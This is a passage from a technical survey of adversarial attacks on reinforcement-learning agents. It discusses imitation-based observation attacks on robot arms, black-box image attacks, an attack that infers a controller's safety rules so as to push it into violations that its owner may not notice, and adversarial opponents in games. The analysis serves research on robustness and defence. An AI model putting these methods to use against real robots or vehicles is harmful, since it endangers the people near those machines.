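The difficulty of the movement is probably one factor. A push in roughly the right direction shuts a drawer, and random noise alone shut it in 22 per cent of episodes. Opening a drawer takes both grasping and force, according to McLean and colleagues, and an arm trained only to push drawers shut may never have learned a grip that a false observation could trigger. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the results either, because BIA made an arm that had learned to press a handle down pull it up in every episode.

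Yamabe and colleagues tried six budgets from 0.05 to 0.5 on the four window and drawer tasks, and the attack reward rose with the budget on each. At the larger budgets, the reward came close to the demonstrator's score for closing the window and closing the drawer.

At small budgets, the attacks on these two closing tasks worked perfectly in some episodes and failed completely in others. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the starting position, because from some positions the victim would have to take actions it rarely chooses. If so, an attacker who could wait for a favourable position would do better than the average results.

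On some tasks, targeted PGD with a budget of 10 still earned less than BIA with 0.3.

### Recordings and computing time

On the window and drawer tasks, Yamabe and colleagues found that BIA did about as well with four demonstration episodes as with 20, but worse with only one. They suggest that one episode covers too little of the range of starting positions to train the discriminator well. Most of this evidence comes from the two closing tasks, because the attack rarely or never succeeded at the opening tasks even with 20 episodes.

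The demonstrator was also a fully trained policy, which probably behaves much the same way every time. Yamabe and colleagues expect the attacker to need more recordings when the starting positions or the effects of actions are more random.

They also tested demonstrators of different quality. Each pair of figures in the table gives the demonstrator's own score, then the attack reward BIA achieved by imitating it.

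| Attacker's task | Weak demonstrator | Middling demonstrator | Fully trained demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 803, 777 | 3,389, 3,298 | 4,543, 3,962 |
| Open window | 461, 358 | 2,076, 585 | 4,508, 566 |
| Close drawer | 1,029, 1,470 | 3,480, 4,252 | 4,868, 4,760 |
| Open drawer | 1,175, 1,278 | 2,544, 1,169 | 4,713, 1,556 |

The attacked victim closed the window about as well or as badly as the demonstrator, because BIA imitates clumsy behaviour as readily as skilled behaviour. For opening the window, replacing the middling demonstrator with one that scored more than twice as much made no difference, so the recordings were evidently not what limited the attack on that task.

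In the drawer-closing task, the attacked victim scored higher than both of the poorer demonstrators. The middling demonstrator's scores had a standard deviation of 1,744 points between episodes, whereas the attacked victim scored about 4,252 almost every time. This result is encouraging for an attacker who has to record demonstrations by remote control and can't match a trained agent, but it only applies to a task that the victim is easily pushed into.

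Training BIA took 6.2 hours, about three times as long as training an undefended victim for one of the window tasks. It took almost as long (6.1 hours) when the attacker couldn't see the victim's actions. Trying all 30 combinations of learning rates one after another would take about 186 hours per task, compared with 69 for SA-RL's 16 combinations.

A single BIA training run takes about as long as targeted PGD spends searching over 600 attacked episodes, at 37 seconds per episode, so BIA saves time beyond that point. This comparison doesn't count BIA's higher success rate.

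### Attacking without seeing the victim's actions

Hiding the victim's actions from the attacker made little difference. The no-box version scored within about 10 per cent of the black-box version on every task, and it succeeded in 276 of 500 episodes, compared with 289 for the black-box version.

Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to Meta-World's deterministic physics, which lets the attacker infer most of what matters about a motor command from its effect. The states probably help too, because each one also includes the previous moment's measurements, which show how the gripper has just moved.

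The experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding the actions, because the two versions used different imitation algorithms. If OPOLO suited these tasks better than DAC, it could have made up for some of the lost information.

Because the tasks are deterministic, they cannot show how much worse the no-box attack would perform on a real arm, whose gripper may slip and whose motors may respond unevenly. Yamabe and colleagues' published results for other environments cover only the black-box version.

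### Making a walking robot go faster

Yamabe and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the victim earn more of its own reward, rather than perform an opposed task. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they attacked three simulated bodies that earn more reward the further they move to the right. The motivating example is an attacker who wants a self-driving car to drive too fast, although its owner has deliberately limited its speed for safety. The victims had learned to move only moderately well, and the demonstrators were well trained.

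| Body | Victim without attack | Demonstrator | BIA, black-box | SA-RL | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,027 | 4,574 | 4,423 | 4,681 | 3,975 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,178 | 3,688 | 3,602 | 4,023 | 2,823 |
| Hopper | 1,405 | 3,513 | 3,198 | 3,056 | 1,673 |

All three attacks made the bodies move better on false observations than on true ones. This shows that a victim's network can produce a more effective gait than the one it normally uses.

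SA-RL beat BIA on Ant and HalfCheetah. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different objectives. SA-RL optimises only reward, so it can leave the victim alone while the victim is already moving right. BIA is optimised to match the demonstrator's whole behaviour, so it keeps changing a gait that was already useful, which can make the body less stable.

This may well happen, but the scores suggest a simpler cause for part of the gap. BIA imitates the demonstrator, so it has no incentive to outscore it. It reached about 97 per cent of the demonstrator's score on Ant and 98 per cent on HalfCheetah. SA-RL has no such limit and outscored the demonstrator on both. On HalfCheetah, 335 of the 421 points separating the two attacks lie above the demonstrator's score. On Hopper, where neither attack reached the demonstrator's score, BIA did slightly better than SA-RL. That would be surprising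 if disturbing a useful gait were the main problem, because Hopper has to balance on one leg.

A further MuJoCo experiment used fully trained victims and a target policy trained on the reversed reward. The most damaging attack cut the score from 4,720 to 850 on Ant, from 3,680 to 160 on HalfCheetah and from 3,290 to 820 on Hopper. The results do not identify which attack did this, so they show how vulnerable the victims were but not how effective BIA was.

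### Coordinates and images

Yamabe and colleagues also tested the attack in MiniGrid on a different kind of agent, which crosses a small grid to reach a goal and chooses from a short list of actions. As before, the victims were only moderately good and the attacker wanted them to do better. Each task was run twice, once with the state given as coordinates and once as a colour image.

| Grid and observation | Victim without attack | Demonstrator | BIA, black-box | SA-RL | PA-AD |
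|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, coordinates | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 16 × 16, coordinates | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 8 × 8, image | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 16 × 16, image | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

When the observations were coordinates, BIA brought the victim almost to the demonstrator's level, so the attack can work on a victim with a short list of actions. When the observations were images, BIA raised the score by only about 0.1, and even this gain is uncertain because the results varied so much between episodes (a standard deviation of 0.20 or more).

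SA-RL did just as poorly as BIA on images even though it had the true reward, so the discriminator probably wasn't what caused the failure. The budget of 3/255 of the brightness range per pixel was large enough, since PA-AD reached 0.92 and 0.94 within it. False images that steer the victim therefore exist, but BIA and SA-RL did not find them.

BIA thus shares SA-RL's difficulty with large observations, which PA-AD avoids only by using access to the victim's network. This limit is serious because many robots and vehicles rely on cameras. Yamabe and colleagues leave targeted black-box attacks on image-based agents to future work.

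### A black-box attack on images that uses rewards

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, attacked image-based agents without access to the agents' networks. Their attack aims to minimise the victim's reward, which is easier than making it perform a chosen behaviour because a robot can fail in many ways. The attacker also observes the victim's reward during training.

A false image in their experiments consists of 3 × 84 × 84 = 21,168 numbers. Instead of trying out changes to all of them, the attacker trains a *shadow critic*, Q(ŝ,a). This network predicts how much reward the victim will collect from now on if it has just seen the false image ŝ, has taken action a, and the attack continues. Because the critic belongs to the attacker, the attacker can compute its gradient for every pixel. A second network, the generator, uses that gradient to learn which perturbation to add to each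 image. Training the generator minimises the average of

L = −log D(ŝ) + λQ(ŝ,a)

The second term pushes the predicted reward down. In the first term, D is a discriminator that estimates the probability that the image is unaltered, so the term rewards perturbations that look natural. BIA's discriminator compares behaviours instead of images. When Huang and colleagues removed D, the attack did about as much damage, but the false images differed more from the originals.

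The critic has to learn from images that the attacker has already falsified. If it learns from clean images, its predictions are less reliable where the attack needs them. On one simulated walking task, training the critic on clean images raised the victim's score under attack from 36 to 118.

The attack also includes a *world model*, a network that learns to predict the next image and reward, so the attacker can simulate four steps for every real one. On the control tasks, training took 160,000 real steps and 800,000 queries to the victim, compared with 4 million of each for SA-RL and PA-AD. Without the world model, the attack needed 800,000 of each. The world model doesn't reduce queries because the victim still has to choose an action for each simulated image.

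The table gives the victim's reward, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last three tasks are Atari games, where training took 80,000 real steps and 400,000 queries.

| Task | No attack | SEBA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 1.6 | 272 | 147 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 36 | 631 | 324 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 17 | 326 | 186 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 0.3 | 593 | 45 |
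| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 332 | 25 |
| Freeway | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | 18 | −21 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 982 | 7,400 | 443 |

SEBA did more damage than SA-RL on every task, and only white-box PA-AD beat it on the Atari games. Black-box attacks on images are therefore possible, at least with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is more than twice the budget used in MiniGrid. BIA seems to have failed on images because of its search method, so a different method might succeed.

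The results provide much less evidence about whether an attacker can choose what an image-based victim does. Huang and colleagues did run a targeted test, in which the attacker tried to keep one of the victim's motor commands within a narrow range, such as between −0.6 and −0.4 for the fifth of six commands in Walker Walk. The attack succeeded at 91 to 99 per cent of steps across five tasks, compared with 37 to 77 per cent for PGD.

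But holding one command in a fixed range is much simpler than making a robot open a window, which takes several commands that change in the right order. The test results do not include how the bodies moved in response. They also omit how often the command would have been in range without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the false images.

To use simulated images, SEBA's attacker must also be able to send the victim pictures of situations that never occurred and read its outputs. BIA does not need this access, because its attacker only falsifies what the victim observes during operation.

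An attacker might combine the two methods by training the shadow critic on the reward from BIA's discriminator instead of the victim's reward. Huang and colleagues mention the 2024 version of BIA as related work but did not test it or try this combination. It would add at least one difficulty, because the discriminator's reward function changes throughout training while the victim's stays fixed. The critic and the world model would therefore have to keep relearning what counts as a good result.

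## An attack on safe controllers built from recordings of safe behaviour

BIA needs recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants, and the attacker has to run the real victim on false observations throughout training. Fan and colleagues' attack, which aims to make the victim break its safety limits, needs neither. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller doing its job safely, and never runs the victim while preparing the attack.

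The recordings show almost no violations, so the attacker has to infer what the controller has been avoiding. The method for this comes from research meant to make robots safer.

### Reward and safety cost

A car that earns reward for speed will drive too fast unless something in its training discourages it. The designer could subtract a penalty for speeding from the reward, but would have to guess how large to make it. *Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps the two apart. At each step the environment returns a reward r and a *safety cost* c, which is typically 1 if the agent has broken a safety rule and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that

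maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d

where J(π, r) is the policy's expected total reward, J(π, c) is its expected total safety cost, and d is the highest acceptable cost.

Many algorithms of this kind, including PPO-Lagrangian, still use a penalty but adjust it automatically. They train the policy on r − λc and, after each round, update the weight λ:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J(π, c) − d ) )

If the limit is 5, the policy's cost is 15 and the step size η is 0.01, then λ rises by 0.1 and violations carry a heavier penalty in the next round. Once the cost drops below 5, λ falls.

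An attack that lowers a controller's reward does not necessarily make it dangerous. For example, the attack might only make a car stop, which doesn't break a speed limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that raising the reward works better. By definition, the best safe policy earns the most reward of all the policies that respect the safety limit, so any policy that earns more must break that limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues call such policies "tempting", and an attacker can push the victim toward one by choosing false observations that raise the victim's reward.

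Their Max-reward attack searches for the false state ŝ that maximises

E[ Q_r(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ)

Q_r is the victim's *critic*, which estimates the reward still to come. The Max-cost attack uses a second critic, Q_c, for the safety cost. Both attacks need gradients through the victim's policy as well as its critics. In a task where a car drives along a corridor under a speed limit, each attack, with a budget of 0.05, raised the average safety cost from 0.16 to about 184 and the car's reward from 561 to 625. A comparison attack that changed the victim's action as much as possible whenever the victim was in a risky state raised the cost only to 3.7.

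An owner may not notice such an attack. Liu and colleagues point out that speed and progress toward a goal are easy to monitor, but a safety violation may go undetected until there is a collision.

### Inferring the safety rule

Fan and colleagues' attacker has neither the critics nor the safety rule, and uses *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* to recover a substitute for the rule from the recordings. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent that earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but an expert always takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower one. Someone who knows the reward but doesn't know about the lion can still conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

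This inference depends on the reward. An expert's failure to visit a place means little if there was nothing to gain there, but much more if going there would have brought a high reward.

Fan and colleagues adapt an algorithm that Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, designed for teaching robots unwritten rules, such as not breaking the plates. The algorithm alternates between training a policy of its own, the *learner* π_L, and training a score ĉ that is high for behaviour it takes to be unsafe:

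1. Train π_L to maximise the task reward J(π_L, r), subject to J(π_L, ĉ) ≤ J(π_E, ĉ), where π_E is the recorded expert.
2. Choose ĉ to make J(π_L, ĉ) − J(π_E, ĉ) as large as possible, with a term that keeps the score from fitting the data too closely.

At first, the score restricts nothing, so the learner does whatever earns the most reward. In a corridor task, it would probably drive far too fast. The second step then gives fast driving a high score, because the learner does it and the expert doesn't. The learner slows down and finds another way to earn more reward than the expert, and the second step adjusts the score again. As the learner grows more like the expert, the two become harder to tell apart, so the second step compares the recordings with all the earlier learners as well as the latest one.

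In practice, the second step amounts to training a classifier. Kim and colleagues label the learner's data +1 and the expert's −1 and train a network to predict the label with the smallest squared error. If a fraction p of the visits to some state come from the learner, the best prediction for that state, with no limit on the network's output, is

ĉ = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

If the learner visits a state nine times as often as the expert, p is 0.9 and the score is 0.8; if both visit it equally often, the score is 0. The score therefore measures whether the learner or the expert visits a state more often, and only indirectly whether the state is unsafe.

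A network trained on recordings of safe behaviour can mistake unfamiliar states for unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues show this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the robot can walk through walls but incurs a penalty. When trained on recordings of a single route, the network learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the other routes. With recordings of ten routes, it learned approximately the right maze. An attacker with recordings of one task is closer to the single-route case, and may waste effort pushing the victim into states that are unusual but harmless.

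The score can also differ from the true rule in a way that helps the attacker. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the method recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set of states where failure has already happened. A driver who never hits trees also never drives toward one too fast to stop, so recordings of that driver can't distinguish a rule against hitting trees from a rule against approaching them too fast to stop. In their simulations of a vehicle steering around a round obstacle, the region the score marked as unsafe was larger when the vehicle was less agile.

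Fan and colleagues' attack looks only one step ahead. A score of this kind could partly make up for that, because pushing the victim into a state with a high score might make a collision certain several steps later. The advantage should be small for a rule such as a speed limit, because a speeding car can obey it again almost at once by braking.

### From the score to a false observation

Two more models connect the score to the victim's observations. The attacker keeps the learner π_L as the surrogate, and trains a network f̂ on recorded transitions to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the small change δ that maximises

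ĉ( f̂( s, π_L(s + δ) ) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

The surrogate receives the false observation s + δ and chooses an action. The dynamics model predicts where that action leads from the true observation s, and the score rates the prediction. If the surrogate reacts to false observations as the victim does, a δ that makes the prediction look unsafe should make the victim unsafe too.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is a product of three factors:

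∇_δ = (∂π_L/∂ŝ)ᵀ (∂f̂/∂a)ᵀ ∇ĉ(s′)

From left to right, the three terms measure how the surrogate's action changes with the false observation, how the next observation changes with the action, and how the score changes with the next observation. All three come from the attacker's own networks.

Suppose a car is driving just below its speed limit, and the surrogate increases the throttle by 0.5 for each unit the reported speed falls. The dynamics model predicts that the speed rises by 0.2 for each unit of throttle, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of speed. Raising the reported speed by one unit would therefore change the score by −0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = −0.3, so the attacker reports a lower speed instead. If the victim reacts as the surrogate does, it accelerates past the limit.

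The search works like targeted PGD, with 25 updates of 0.05ε at each step. It uses only the signs of the gradient, so the attack can tolerate models that are quite inaccurate about the gradient's size, but a wrong sign does much more harm. For example, if the victim actually eased off the throttle when it received a lower speed, the attack would make it drive more slowly than it would without the attack.

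The first version of the paper includes a theorem that if the learned score is within ξ of the true safety cost everywhere, and a perturbation produces a score above η, the true cost must be above η − ξ. The theorem is correct but gives little assurance that the attack will work, because it evaluates the cost at the false state, while the environment is still in the true one. Its assumption that the score is accurate everywhere is also very strong. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy trained under the learned rule will perform well and be nearly as safe as the expert, but explain that recovering the rule itself is much harder. If two rules differ only in states that the expert never visits, it may not be possible to tell from the recordings which is correct.

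### What the attacker still needs

Fan and colleagues call their attack demonstration-guided. It does not require running the victim in advance, but it needs several things that the recordings do not provide.

One requirement is an environment that matches the victim's task. The learner has to repeatedly act, find rewarding behaviour and be corrected, so the attacker needs a simulator or a similar machine to practise on. Unlike in BIA's victim-in-the-loop training, the attacker runs only its own policy. A competitor who builds the same kind of robot could do this training without obtaining a copy of the victim's controller.

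The attacker also needs the reward for the victim's ordinary task, so the attack is not reward-free. Without it, the learner would have no reason to do anything that the expert avoided. The attacker never sees the rewards that the victim earns or any labels that mark steps as safe or unsafe. Most work on inferring constraints also requires a task reward. For example, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) assumes that the rewards are observable and only the safety costs are not.

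This requirement may be easy to meet. Anwar and colleagues argue that the main task is often easy to express as a reward, and that the hard part is writing down everything the agent must not do. A reward for driving quickly along a corridor is simpler to write than one for opening a window with a robot arm. The attacker does not have to list what the agent must not do, and the attack always aims to make the victim break whatever rule the recordings reflect. An attacker who wants the victim to do something specific, such as turning into a particular street, would need a different method.

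The recordings must include actions as well as observations, because the dynamics model has to learn what each action does. During the attack, the attacker does not need to see the victim's actions, but it must control the victim's observations at every step, as BIA's attacker does.

### Results in five simulated tasks

The victims were five trained controllers, one per task. One task is driving in the MetaDrive simulator. The other four use a simulated car or drone, and their episodes last at most 300 steps. In the "Circle" tasks, the agent earns reward for circling but must not cross a boundary on either side. In the "Run" tasks, it earns reward for moving fast along a corridor with a speed limit. Each victim supplied its own 20 recordings, a total of 6,000 steps per victim in the car and drone tasks.

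The table gives the safety cost per episode, averaged over 50 episodes. Each step adds at most 1, so the highest possible total in the car and drone tasks is 300.

| Task | What counts as a violation | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Driving faster than 10 km/h | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | Crossing the boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | Leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
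| DroneCircle | Crossing the boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | Leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |

At the largest budget, the car and the drone in the Run tasks broke a rule at more than 250 of the 300 steps. Violations were much rarer in MetaDrive, where the cost rose from almost nothing to 11.93. The victim exceeded the speed limit at about 12 steps per episode, and an episode can last for 1,001 steps. The return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, or about 4 per cent, so an owner who watched only the return would hardly have noticed.

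DroneRun is a weaker example of a hidden attack, because the drop in the victim's return might well alert its owner. The victim earned about 1,137 without an attack. Under attack, it earned 829 at the smallest budget and 964 at the largest, which are 27 and 15 per cent below normal. Fan and colleagues point out that the return rose with the budget while the safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.

The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 conditions, which covered three budgets for each task. The exceptions were CarRun at a budget of 0.05 and DroneRun at 0.05 and 0.10. Beating noise is weak evidence of the attack's strength, but noise was the only other attack in these simulations that also lacked access to the victim. The victims may still have been vulnerable at the budgets where the attack did no better than noise. In Liu and colleagues' version of the car's corridor task,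 attacks that used the victim's critics caused violations at most steps with a budget of 0.05.

The attack also beat both Max-cost and Max-reward in 7 of the 15 conditions, including all three for MetaDrive. An attacker with less information can do better because those two attacks rely on the victim's critics, which are only estimates. PPO-Lagrangian does not need critics of this form, and Liu and colleagues had to train them specially for their attacks. A critic whose estimate barely changes within the budget gives the attacker little guidance.

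The choice of budgets may have improved these totals slightly. The budgets were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for three of the car and drone tasks, but 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for DroneCircle, which Fan and colleagues describe as the range in which the total cost increases with the budget.

### Why a stronger attack can have a lower cost

DroneCircle needed different budgets because an episode can end early. The total safety cost is the average cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, and a strong attack can raise the average cost while shortening the episode, for example by making the drone crash at step 50, after which no more violations can occur.

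As the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. At the smallest budget, almost every episode ran its full length, so the total cost per episode was about 0.092 × 295 = 27. At the largest, the total would have been 0.264 × 300 = 79 if episodes had run their full length, but only 26 if they had lasted 100 steps on average, even though the drone was breaking the rule almost three times as often as at the smallest budget.

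The total safety cost therefore understates the severity of the most violent attacks. In MetaDrive, collisions and leaving the road end the episode without adding to the safety cost, so a controller could even get a better total by crashing early. Reporting the cost per step together with the rate of early endings is more accurate.

### The score and the surrogate tested separately

The attack depends on a learned score and a surrogate, and either could explain its successes and failures. To test the score, Fan and colleagues shuffled the labels that marked observations as the expert's or the learner's, trained the score again, and used it in the same attack. This scrambled score has the same type of network and the same training as the real one but contains no information about safety. They took gradients through the victim itself, so the surrogate played no part in this test.

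They also tried a simpler attack that uses a *deviation score* to treat anything unlike the recordings as unsafe. They fitted three such scores to the 20 recordings alone, without a learner, and ran the rest of the attack through the surrogate as usual.

The table compares the average safety costs at a budget of 0.10. The results with the victim's gradients and those for random noise come from 20 episodes each, and the others from the main attack's settings. (The paper does not give the figure for the best deviation score on DroneRun.)

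| Score | Gradients from | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | None | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Best deviation score | Surrogate | 62.6 | 32.3 | 17.8 | |
| Learned score | Surrogate | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Scrambled score | Victim | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Learned score | Victim | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

The learned score did more damage than the scrambled one on every task, so it contains useful information about what is unsafe. How much that information adds varies by task. On CarRun, the scrambled score still produced a cost of 49.8, compared with 70.2 for the learned score, probably because a car driving near its limits will break them if an attack pushes it persistently in almost any direction. On DroneCircle, the scrambled score was hardly better than noise.

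The learned score also beat the best deviation score in 9 of the 12 conditions for the car and the drone, so the learner's search for profitable behaviour adds information that the recordings alone do not contain. In the other three, the attack did worse than noise.

The attack seems to have failed on DroneRun because the surrogate reacted to false observations differently from the victim, which is the usual weakness of attacks that rely on a copy. The learned score itself was good, since it raised the cost to 267.1, close to the maximum, when the attack used the victim's own gradients. With the surrogate's gradients, the cost was only 65.6, about half of what noise achieved. On CarCircle, however, replacing the victim with the surrogate barely weakened the attack.

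An attacker who never runs the victim cannot tell these two cases apart in advance. On DroneRun, random noise would have worked better at a budget of 0.10, but the attacker would have learned this only by attacking.

### Recordings of a different controller

If the attack required recordings of the victim itself, an owner could protect a controller by keeping those recordings secret. Fan and colleagues tested whether it does by taking recordings from one policy, the *donor*, and attacking another that had learned the same task independently. They ran 11 donor-victim pairings on the four car and drone tasks, at three budgets each.

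Recordings of another policy, the donor, typically worked as well as the victim's own. The median ratio of the cost with the donor's recordings to the cost with the victim's was 1.03. Attacks using the donor's recordings beat random noise in 25 of 33 conditions, compared with 19 of 33 for attacks using the victim's. On CarCircle, the choice of recordings never changed the average cost by more than 12.5.

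This result is the most worrying one for anyone who publishes robot data, because the recordings may also help an attacker against other people's controllers. It fits the method, since the score is supposed to capture what is unsafe in the task, which should be much the same for every competent controller. Fan and colleagues did not test recordings from a different task or from a robot that moves differently. Qadri and colleagues give reason to expect the attack to transfer poorly there, since the learned score depends on how quickly the recorded machine can brake and turn.

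Results varied widely around the median. On CarRun, the attack failed with the victims' own recordings but worked with a donor's, in both directions. At a budget of 0.10, switching to the donor's recordings raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. Fan and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of violations, which occurred at only about one step in 2,000, and suggest that an attacker could replace a failed score by switching recordings. But if the two directions involve the same pair of policies, each set of recordings failed against the policy that produced it and worked against the other, which the quality of the recordings alone can't explain. In one DroneRun pairing, the donor's recordings failed in one direction.

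Using the victims' own recordings, the attack beat noise in 9 of 12 conditions (75 per cent) on the car and drone controllers in the main experiment, but in only 58 per cent of conditions in this experiment, which used a wider set of victims. One trained victim per task is too few to show how often the attack works.

### A trial on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot, a ROSMASTER R2, on an indoor track. Its controller had learned on the robot itself to drive quickly while keeping to a speed limit. The controller receives 130 numbers, of which 128 come from an encoder that compresses each camera image and the other two are the measured forward speed and rate of turn. The attacker could shift each number by up to 0.1.

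Each run lasted up to 300 steps and ended early if the robot left the track. Unlike in the simulations, the remaining steps then counted as violations, so leaving the track raised the cost instead of lowering it. The Max-cost attack also differed from the simulated version by using a critic that estimates the future safety cost from the state alone, so it needed no gradients through the victim's policy.

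| Attack | Gradients from | Runs that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Change the action as much as possible (squared distance) | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Change the action as much as possible (policy divergence) | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Learned safety score | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
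| Max-cost | Victim's cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Change the action as much as possible (squared distance) | Victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Learned safety score | Victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Without access to the victim's network, the attacker drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, in half of them within about 93 steps. This is stronger evidence than the simulations provide, because two of the rival attacks used the same surrogate and did much less damage, which suggests that the learned score accounts for the difference. When the attacker had the victim's own gradients, however, changing the action as much as possible worked just as well.

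The cost percentages add little information beyond this. A run that ends at step 93 leaves 207 steps undriven, so its cost is at least 69 per cent whatever the robot did before. The safety rule covered speed and turning but not leaving the track, which the robot's training had penalised through the reward instead.

The samples are small, particularly the five runs with random noise. If noise sent the robot off the track 45 per cent of the time, all five runs would still stay on it about one time in 20. Even so, a difference of 17 of 19 against none of 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The runs took place in four sessions over two days, and Fan and colleagues did not alternate between the attacks, so changing conditions could have affected the comparison. In each session that included a rival attack through the surrogate, the learned score had the higher average cost.

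The trial assumes that the attacker has broken into the robot's perception software and can rewrite the 130 numbers after the encoder produces them. Nobody tried to fool the camera with a projected light or a printed pattern, and it is unclear whether any physical change to the scene could produce the required numbers. An intruder with this much control might also be able to send commands directly to the motors. Falsifying the observations would then be useful mainly for disguising the attack, since the controller's records would show it responding normally to what it received.

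## Opponents in two-player games that learn by imitation

An attacker who cannot alter the victim's observations may still be able to join the game as another player and look for moves that the victim handles badly. The victim's observations remain accurate, so there is no attack budget. The attacker is limited by the rules of the game and by what its own player can do. For example, another driver can brake in front of a self-driving car but cannot make a building disappear from the car's camera image.

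*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of attack by using reinforcement learning to train an opponent against a fixed victim, with the result of the game as the reward. In a game where a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker, a blocker trained this way won 86 per cent of rounds without ever standing up, while a normal blocker won 47 per cent.

The opponent won by confusing the runner rather than blocking it. The runner won 99 per cent of rounds when Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from it.

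The attacker treats the fixed victim as part of the environment, as in SA-RL, but chooses the opponent's moves instead of a false state. The attack therefore doesn't need the victim's network, but it does need a reward and extensive live play (20 million steps in these experiments). Later attacks add imitation to make training more effective or to reduce the number of games against the real victim.

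### Forecasting the victim's next move

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train an *imitator* alongside the opponent. The imitator is a surrogate that the attacker uses to predict the victim's actions, rather than to compute false observations. For example, an opponent that predicts a sumo wrestler's lunge can step aside.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The opponent plays the victim, and the attacker records the states and the victim's actions.
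2. The imitator learns to copy these actions with GAIL, using a discriminator D that gives high ratings to the victim's actions.
3. The opponent updates its own policy by reinforcement learning, with the imitator's predicted action as an extra input.

The opponent's reward at each step is its own game reward minus the victim's, so the attacker has to know both players' rewards. Bui and colleagues take this objective from an attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2021. Training the opponent took 35 million steps, so the imitator did not reduce the amount of live play.

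In a second version, the imitator also tries to beat the opponent. Its reward for action b is

log D(s,b) − r(s)

where r is the opponent's game reward. Early in training there is little recorded play to imitate, and the second term gives the imitator something else to learn from. The opponent then practises with forecasts of a somewhat stronger player than the real victim.

The imitator's only input is the state, which the opponent also observes, so the opponent could work out anything in the imitator's forecast for itself. An ideal learner would therefore gain nothing from the forecast, and any benefit must come from making the opponent's learning easier.

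Training the two together raises a problem, because the imitator learns from games against an opponent that keeps changing. Bui and colleagues prove a bound on the harm this does. If the imitator trained against one version of the opponent and then faces another, its objective differs from the best achievable value by at most

2K · max √KL, with the maximum over all states

The KL divergence here measures how differently the two versions of the opponent move. K is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and ratings between 0.1 and 0.9, 2K is about 131,000, while the objective can vary by only several hundred, so the bound is informative only when the two versions are almost identical. It also concerns only the imitator and does not guarantee that the opponent will win.

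### Results in four games

The experiments used four simulated games: a football penalty, the runner-and-blocker game, sumo between two humanoids, and sumo between two four-legged "ants". The table gives the percentage of 1,000 rounds that each opponent won against the same kind of victim, with the percentage won or drawn in brackets.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | With imitator | With strengthened imitator |
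|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 85 (86) | 89 (90) |
| Runner and blocker | 38 (38) | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 58 (58) | 67 (67) |
| Humanoid sumo | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 73 (88) | 72 (87) |
| Ant sumo | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

Guo and colleagues' attack is the best comparison because it has the same objective without the imitator. Adding the imitator doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo and raised it slightly in the penalty game. It made no difference in ant sumo and lowered the win rate in the runner game, where even the strengthened version only matched Guo and colleagues' attack.

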